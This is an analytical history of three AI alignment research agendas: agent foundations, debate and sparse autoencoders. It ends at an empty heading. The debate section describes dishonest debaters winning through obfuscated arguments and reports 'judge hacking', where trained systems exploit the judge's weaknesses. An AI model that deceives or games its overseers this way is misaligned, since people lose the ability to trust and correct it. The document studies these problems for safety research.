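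Most of the effort went into reliable reasoning. A chess program is separate from the board and can represent all of it. An AI system in the real world is smaller than the world it acts in, has no sharp boundary with it, must reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. MIRI's researchers call the study of such systems *embedded agency*. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that solving these problems wouldn't directly show anyone how to build a safe system. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", or being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had invented calculus.

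### Logical uncertainty

Probability theory handles uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain, but not uncertainty about mathematics. A true mathematical statement holds in every possible world, so a consistent reasoner must give it a probability of 1. Most people would sensibly give a 10 percent chance that the trillionth digit of π is a 7, but this is an error under the theory, which describes a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. *Logical uncertainty* is doubt about consequences that nobody has had time to work out.

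Embedded agents constantly face uncertainty about mathematical facts, including what a program will do. The code and its input determine the answer, but an agent may not have time to run the program. An AI system deciding whether to trust a more capable successor is in this position.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016), which treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if false. On day *n* the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) at which it will buy or sell the share, while a separate program slowly proves theorems.

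The traders in this market are also programs. Each must work out its orders in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader *exploits* the market if, across every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far allow, its losses never exceed a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

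Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one condition:

- **Consistency.** Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 50. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, and one of them must pay $1. If the gap never closed, the trader could repeat this forever, so the two prices must add up to $1 in the limit.
- **Sensible estimates.** Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader who sells it these shares pays out on about one in ten and gains 10 cents per share on average. If no efficient trader can predict the digits any better, the price must approach 10 cents.

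Logical inductors also learn to predict their own beliefs without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The paper proved that a program can satisfy the criterion, roughly as follows:

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and consider more of them each day.
2. Give each trader a budget and stop it before it can lose more. Make the budgets small enough to have a finite total.
3. Add up everyone's orders into one combined order.
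4. Set prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing: at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, and so on.

Suitable prices exist because the rules require orders to change gradually as prices change. If the traders together would buy at a low price and sell at a high one, they would do neither at some price in between. With prices set this way, their combined order never gains more than $1 in total. Because the other traders' losses are limited, a single trader with unlimited gains would push that total past $1, so no such trader exists.

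### What the theorem left undone

This algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. Its guarantees mostly concern its behavior in the limit, so the prices could be absurd for the first million days without violating the criterion. It also doesn't focus on the questions that matter for a decision.

A deeper gap is that logical induction gives no reliable account of what would follow from a false mathematical statement. If a program's code determines that it will choose A, then "it chooses B" is mathematically false, but the program may still need to work out what would happen if it chose B. Logical induction also doesn't address what an agent should want.

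Soares acknowledged these limits, calling logical induction "an interesting hint" about how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works but not a full answer. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) still gave logical uncertainty as a central example of its research problems.

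### New directions and private results, 2017–2018

MIRI began a separate set of projects in 2017. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) said that MIRI started them because its view of the strategic situation had changed, and that work on the agent foundations agenda would continue.

The new projects involved writing software. Their most ambitious aim was to find an alternative that was easier to understand and align than *gradient descent*, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train nearly all neural networks. Soares said the alternative wouldn't have to match existing methods for speed or convenience. Other projects involved looking for transparent ways to carry out parts of thinking, or running experiments on particular alignment problems.

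Soares's reasons for the expansion were mostly optimistic. The 2014 agenda needed a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, while good engineers could contribute to the new work. MIRI also had more money. He felt urgency too, because many of his colleagues were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. And he thought current systems would remain too opaque to align even if others succeeded in making them more robust.

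MIRI was still pursuing the 2014 agenda in parallel and had not rejected it; Soares called it "a major focus". While working on the new projects, he came across a solution to the original version of one of the agenda's problems, *tiling agents*. The problem is to determine when an agent that can modify itself or build a successor will preserve important properties such as safety.

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares worried that a good theory of how to align AI might help others build more powerful AI. He reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this risk first, and that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time. He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, but thought the research would still go faster overall.

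### The verdict of 2020

In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he said the project to find new foundations for AI had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

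MIRI changed course mainly because of a lack of progress. This was decisive because Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, so a slow project might be worth dropping even if it could eventually succeed. His opinion of other people's work had little to do with the decision. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and did not expect to adopt popular ones.

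MIRI wasn't short of money either. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had given it $4.38 million that year, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

The verdict covered the projects begun in 2017, as MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also made clear. Some readers took it as the end of agent foundations, and a MIRI employee corrected them. In 2020, MIRI's researchers also published two new agent foundations frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide a situation. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider, which is likely for any agent smaller than its world.

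Outsiders can't check the verdict on the private projects. MIRI's own account is almost the only evidence that its alternative to gradient descent failed, or that it had ever been promising, whereas anyone with a computer could rerun the experiments on capsule networks.

### Policy and communication, 2024

MIRI supported both research programmes on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a better plan. In early 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

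He gave reasons of several kinds:

- **Progress.** Researchers, including those at MIRI, had learned very little about aligning such systems compared with what was necessary.
- **Timing.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.
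- **Other people's work.** MIRI thought that most of the field was studying side issues or assuming the hardest problems away.
- **A better alternative.** The public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also attributes the change to both less hope for technical work and more hope for agreements between governments. An organisation can drop a research programme because something else looks more useful, even if its opinion of the research hasn't changed.

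In a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, one colleague at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could support work on safety standards.

At first MIRI planned to continue its alignment research. But in June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about "this type of work" producing significant results in time. Unlike the 2020 judgement, this one was about agent foundations itself, but it still concerned what the work could achieve before a deadline. MIRI praised the team's results and did not say that their approach was mistaken.

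A lack of money at MIRI doesn't explain the team's departure. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Its leaders had considered keeping the team as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against it.

### Who continued the work

Abram Demski, a member of the team, had been without a job for over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had no grant yet and asked readers to support him through monthly donations. He planned to keep working on tiling agents, but in public. Secret research had left him somewhat burned out, and, unlike some at MIRI, he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed it considerably.

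Others tried to set up a new organisation for the team. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one organiser reported that a new body called AFFINE had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. AFFINE received relatively little, and individuals still mostly had to apply separately. Small sums can matter in this field. *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, for example, asks for $12,000 a semester so that a philosopher who works on the theory of abstraction can teach less.

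Agent foundations also had researchers outside MIRI. Alex Altair, who runs a small group called Dovetail, put its size at an average of two full-time researchers during 2024 in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, gives rough figures for several related lines of work:

| Line of work | Outputs in 2025 | Estimated full-time researchers | People include |
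|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate | Demski, Altair, Sam Eisenstat |
| Natural abstractions | 10 | 1–10 | John Wentworth, David Lorell |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | Kosoy, Gergely Szűcs |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 | Demski |

Natural abstractions is a theory of how minds form concepts and whether different minds form the same ones. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn. It has the broadest support of the four, with funders including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) and two British government bodies, ARIA and the AI Security Institute.

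The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the entries overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Still, the most popular topics are clearly larger. The same review lists 44 outputs and 50 to 100 researchers for sparse coding, which includes work on sparse autoencoders.

### Failed or unfinished?

The best argument that the agenda failed comes from MIRI's own goal. Soares wanted to clear up enough confusion for future developers to use the results before they built artificial general intelligence. By 2024 MIRI, which knew the work best, no longer expected this to happen. Soares had said that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, the agenda's best-known result, but that they weren't supposed to, since the theory was only meant to reduce confusion. This makes success hard to recognise. A new search algorithm has to beat random search,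 but there is no similar test for whether a theorem has made people less confused.

Supporters can reply that the agenda had little time. It was MIRI's main focus only from 2013 until 2017, when the private projects took over, and there were never many suitable mathematicians. In that time it produced the first theory of logical uncertainty, and later researchers added frameworks for other parts of the problem. No one has shown that the remaining questions are meaningless or impossible to answer, and it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to finish a mathematical theory of agency in a decade.

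The deadline matters less if powerful AI is far off or can be delayed. Someone who expects it in thirty years could accept everything MIRI said about slow progress and still fund agent foundations. A commenter on the June newsletter pointed out that if governments agreed to halt AI development, as MIRI's new strategy sought, researchers would have the extra time agent foundations needs, so MIRI had a reason to keep the work going. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that the work existed.

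Another commenter argued that AI systems might soon speed up research, and that people should keep these ideas ready for them. This is a reasonable argument for continuing at a small scale, but it depends on AI systems being good at this kind of mathematics and on people being able to tell whether the results answer the original questions. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a real agent.

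## AI safety via debate: a proposal that stalled and returned

MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations because it didn't expect significant results in time. Work on another alignment agenda, *debate*, slowed after 2020 because experiments had exposed a weakness that nobody could fix. By 2023, researchers had resumed work on debate.

Debate is a method for the problem of oversight. Developers can train an AI system on people's judgements of its answers, but this fails when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training two AI systems to find the flaws in each other's answers:

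1. Both systems get the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements to a human judge.
3. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each system better at winning.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare everything about the two places. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

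### What a weak judge could check in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. An opponent who looks for flaws extends the range further, and so does each extra round of replies. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

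One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers 15 and 11. Bob knows the second half contains only 10, so he challenges that number, and Alice has to divide the second half in the same way. After at most seven divisions, she is left claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime. The judge only has to check that her numbers add up and that 99 is 9 × 11. Two hundred divisions would be enough for a range of 10⁶⁰ numbers, far too many for any existing computer to count.

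Bob can do this only because he knows the correct count for every range. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy rather than a prediction about real systems.

### Six pixels of a digit

Language models in 2018 couldn't sustain a serious argument, so the first experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST. The judge was a network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

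| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar can switch digits | Honest wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The headline rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent overstates the benefit, because when the liar committed to a digit, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. Without commitment, the judge chose among all ten, and the gains were 11.5 and 15 points. However, Irving and colleagues made the committed version harder for the honest side by trying all nine possible lies and counting the debate as lost if any worked.

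The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, and they used a search program to choose them instead of learning to debate. They knew more than the judge but didn't have to reason better. The experiment therefore showed that an honest debater can have an advantage in one simple game, but it didn't settle the main question.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a harder test, in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They chose judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question, so that the judges could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves.

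Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. Because the debaters were human, a teammate who hadn't seen the rest of the debate stood in for the copy. Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, told Tom Reed in a 2026 80,000 Hours podcast that the team kept finding and fixing flaws until they reached one they couldn't fix.

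They called it an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can locate. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the debaters argue about whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, and a quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them.

The dishonest debater says the number is prime. He divides the range where the smaller factor could be in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and no existing computer can do that. After ten rounds of halving, the argument has 1,024 claims, and all but one are true. If the honest debater challenges one at random, she has about a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the lie.

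The honest debater can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano conceded that in this example the honest debater might convince the judge by explaining that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. In physics the difference was less obvious, and they thought they could build such flawed arguments for every question they had studied. They hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

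They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

### The quiet years

Barnes and Christiano had begun to consider a different approach, which would give people reasons to trust what a model had learned from data without checking each answer by argument. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would suit it better than experiments with people.

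The forum posts that link to their report roughly show what followed. Three with "debate" in the title appeared between January and April 2021. The only one in the next two and a half years was an interview with Irving in July 2022. Two more appeared in late 2023, including a progress report on debate work at Anthropic, and another five appeared between 2024 and July 2026.

This count misses work published elsewhere. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two 2022 papers that tested debate on questions about a text. The gap in theoretical work was longer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) includes a short history that lists no new protocol between the 2020 report and *doubly-efficient debate*, which came out in 2023. Irving had meanwhile moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led a team on scalable alignment,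 as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*.

### Debates between language models

Sam Bowman's research group was among the newcomers. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described debate between AI systems with a human judge as the group's main agenda for oversight. He credited the 2018 paper and later work by Irving, Barnes and others.

The new experiments usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a passage that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Debate beat consultancy, but Elasky and colleagues point out that its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the relevant evidence. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a judge can supervise a better reasoner.

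Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation by testing weak AI judges with stronger debaters on mathematics, coding, logic and problems that included images. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller in these tests, and it was weak or absent when the judge could see all the information.

The comparison also slightly favored debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with consultancy than with debate in experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A consultant who has to defend a false answer is a weak baseline, much like the neglected versions of random search in early papers on architecture search.

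Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. One model proposed a solution it judged correct, and in the debate version a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

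| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

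The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, and the gains of 1.4 and −0.2 points are indistinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, judges mostly stopped approving wrong solutions. A large gap in ability between debater and judge wasn't enough, since the programming pair with the widest gap showed no gain. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

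They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which many rounds extend what a judge can assess by narrowing a dispute to one checkable point. Irving told Reed that current models lose accuracy after a few turns and then break down. He expects much more capable systems to argue for longer, so today's experiments cannot test the most important part of the proposal.

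AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the contrast in its title on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all about scientific and technological discoveries. The AI judges in Elasky's three successful pairs did improve, so the result doesn't hold for every model and task. Still, a failure with an AI judge is weak evidence that debate would fail with a human judge.

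### A protocol that doesn't require finding the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate avoided obfuscated arguments by making debaters write out every step for a person to check. This gave up the main attraction of debate, which was to settle a huge argument by examining a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep that advantage with different rules:

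1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice now defends the false claim that the 600-digit number is prime by saying that each of 1,024 ranges contains no factor. Bob gives each of these claims a probability of 99.9 percent, which is consistent with one of them being false. To win, Alice would have to show that his probability for a particular range is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. Under the old rules, he would have had to find the false claim himself.

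This can make an honest Alice lose. If her correct argument needs all of its 1,024 steps, Bob can defeat it by expressing slight doubt about each. The protocol therefore works only for claims with a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the steps' probabilities don't affect the conclusion much. Without such an argument, the judge rejects even a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error. They proved that an honest Bob, with computing effort comparable to Alice's, wins on average against a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable.

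The protocol rejects arguments that could contain hidden flaws, rather than finding the flaws themselves. It makes precise what Barnes and Christiano said in 2020 about robust arguments. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and corrected.

Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed the simpler protocol in "How to Have a Sensitive Debate". Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or challenges one of her smaller claims. Suppose she says that most of 99 published papers support her conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. Over ten independent tries, his chance rises to 94 percent. If she lists only 50 papers, a single bad one overturns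 the majority, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

With this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average, regardless of what the opponent does. But the protocol covers the same class of problems as before. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on those problems without further assumptions about human judgement.

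Even a perfect protocol would leave practical difficulties. Training might never reach the honest strategy, so *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for putting learning at the centre of the theory. A July 2026 forum post reported that training on debate games made proposals more accurate but also led to "judge hacking", or winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled by how the debaters presented true evidence. Irving said of obfuscated arguments in June 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

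### New money

By then Irving had been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Alignment Project funds outside research, including work in complexity theory. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners had brought the project's total funding to £27 million by February 2026.

In June 2026, Irving and others from AISI's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of learning, to start a nonprofit called Resolution. A month later, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depended on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

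Neither sum measures spending on debate alone, because each organisation supports many other topics. Resolution's first research areas also include agent foundations, so the agenda that MIRI gave up in 2024 may get a second large sponsor.

### Why debate came back

The most convincing explanation for the new experiments is that language models improved. The 2018 team had to use pixels and the 2020 team had to use human debaters, because no program could argue in prose. Once models could, researchers could test such debates without human debaters.

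The 2022 experiments came before doubly-efficient debate, so new theory can't have started the return. But doubly-efficient debate did give researchers a reason to think that the obstacle of 2020 might be overcome, and it brought in complexity theorists who had not worked on debate before. The theoretical work depended on a few people much more than the experiments did. Irving kept working on debate through several changes of employer, and Brown-Cohen helped design all three of the later protocols. Khan, Kenton and Elasky, who led experiments, were not on the 2018 or 2020 teams, so the return was not just the same people changing jobs.

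Someone counting papers in mid-2022 could easily have listed debate as abandoned, and a survival rate based on that list would have been too low. Treating an agenda as dead after two quiet years would have led to the same mistake. The reason people stopped is a better guide to whether an agenda will recover than how long it has been quiet. Barnes and Christiano described the obstacle precisely and said which kinds of argument debate could still be trusted with, so others could resume when they had better tools. An agenda is less likely to recover if someone has refuted its central claim. Debate alone can't show how often quiet agendas recover, because it attracts notice for having come back.

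## Sparse autoencoders: a method tested against simpler ones

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked on existing language models from the start, whereas debate depended on later models that could argue in prose. Researchers could therefore soon check whether SAEs did anything that simpler methods couldn't. In the main tests of 2025, the simpler methods usually performed better.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a method in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms and concepts inside a trained neural network. When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers use. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers, but they are unlabeled. If researchers could translate them into concepts, they might notice that a model was deceiving its users even when its answers looked fine. Robert Wiblin,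 an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

### Superposition

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It stores each concept as a direction, or a particular combination of neurons, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts: cats as (1, 0), algebra as (0, 1) and Paris as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both cats and Paris, so its activity alone doesn't show which is in the text. Some researchers dispute the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction.

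### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model:

1. **Activations in.** The SAE takes a list of activations, x, from one layer of the model.
2. **A wide, mostly inactive code.** It computes a much longer list, z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), with one number for each *feature* it has learned. The function σ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few features stay active.
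3. **Reconstruction out.** It rebuilds the activations from those few features: x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction.
4. **Loss.** Training adjusts the weights W, the biases b and the thresholds to minimise L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one.

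Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions for cats, algebra and Paris, and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder. The biases are zero, every threshold is 2.8, and λ is 0.1. For the activations (1.8, 2.6), the encoder computes 1.8 for cats, 2.6 for algebra and 3.16 for Paris. Only Paris is above the threshold. The table compares this code with one that uses the other two features instead:

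| Code (cats, algebra, Paris) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3.16) | (1.90, 2.53) | 0.014 | 1 | 0.114 |
| (1.8, 2.6, 0) | (1.80, 2.60) | 0 | 2 | 0.200 |

The second code gives a perfect reconstruction, but the first has the lower loss. Training therefore favors a simpler description even when it adds a small error.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, they usually have another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it. They can also *steer* the original model by setting a feature to a high value and passing the edited activations on to the next layer.

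### From two papers to millions of features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were already in Andrew Ng's lecture notes in 2011. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) traces the method's recent popularity to a few publications, beginning with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. Another group, led by Hoagy Cunningham, applied SAEs to language models that same year.

In 2024 researchers built much larger SAEs. Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI researchers studied how SAEs improved with size. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Some of these SAEs have about 131,000 features for a single layer, and in the sparsest only about ten are active at a time. Llama Scope, another collection, has millions of features for one of Meta's models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a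 progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science.

The most ambitious hope for SAEs was to break a model's activations down completely into concepts that people could understand, so that researchers could look through the list for anything dangerous. There was little evidence either way on whether SAEs were useful for practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a few promising applications in earlier studies, such as removing bias from a classifier. Each of these studies had examined a single example in detail, and some had compared SAEs with other methods more rigorously than others.

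### AxBench: steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with more than ten other methods on two tasks. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope features.

In the detection task, each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept. A language model wrote the texts, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. The score, *AUROC*, is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

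In the steering task, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero, so a model that only repeats the name of the concept gets no credit.

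One of the simplest methods compared was *difference in means*, which subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Adding a multiple of the result to the model's activations steers the model, and taking the scalar product of the result with the activations detects the concept. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

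| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this comparison is a little unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who wants the model to mention baseball, but it makes the comparison a poor test of whether SAEs have found real concepts. Difference in means is a more informative comparison because it also works by editing activations, and it beat SAEs on both tasks.

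However, difference in means had 144 labelled examples for each concept, whereas the ordinary SAE method relied on the published labels. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many labels were evidently wrong or too narrow, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this partly explained the poor results. But the improved score was only 0.003 higher than a word-counting program's, and steering didn't improve.

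### Probing under difficult conditions

A *linear probe* uses a weighted sum of activations to classify text. Ordinary logistic regression can learn the weights from labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes worked better on SAE features than on raw activations. They concentrated on difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled examples, where SAEs seemed most likely to help because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

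*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than SAE probes in every condition. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, so the researchers also tried combining them with the simpler methods. These combinations were not consistently better than combinations of simple methods alone.

In the forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the team admitted that they had been "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". They "really wanted SAEs to win", but the improvement disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method. The inventors of architecture search programs had made the same mistake when they put too little effort into random search.

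### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task that mattered for safety. They trained probes to detect harmful user requests, even those containing a jailbreak.

They expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar requests, so they trained the probes on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples also came from different collections of prompts than the 4,046 training examples.

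The linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect on the unfamiliar examples, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 SAE features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples, where the team had predicted it would do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of this gap.

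The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. It scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. This doesn't explain why the features themselves worked poorly. The SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

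### Why the team changed direction

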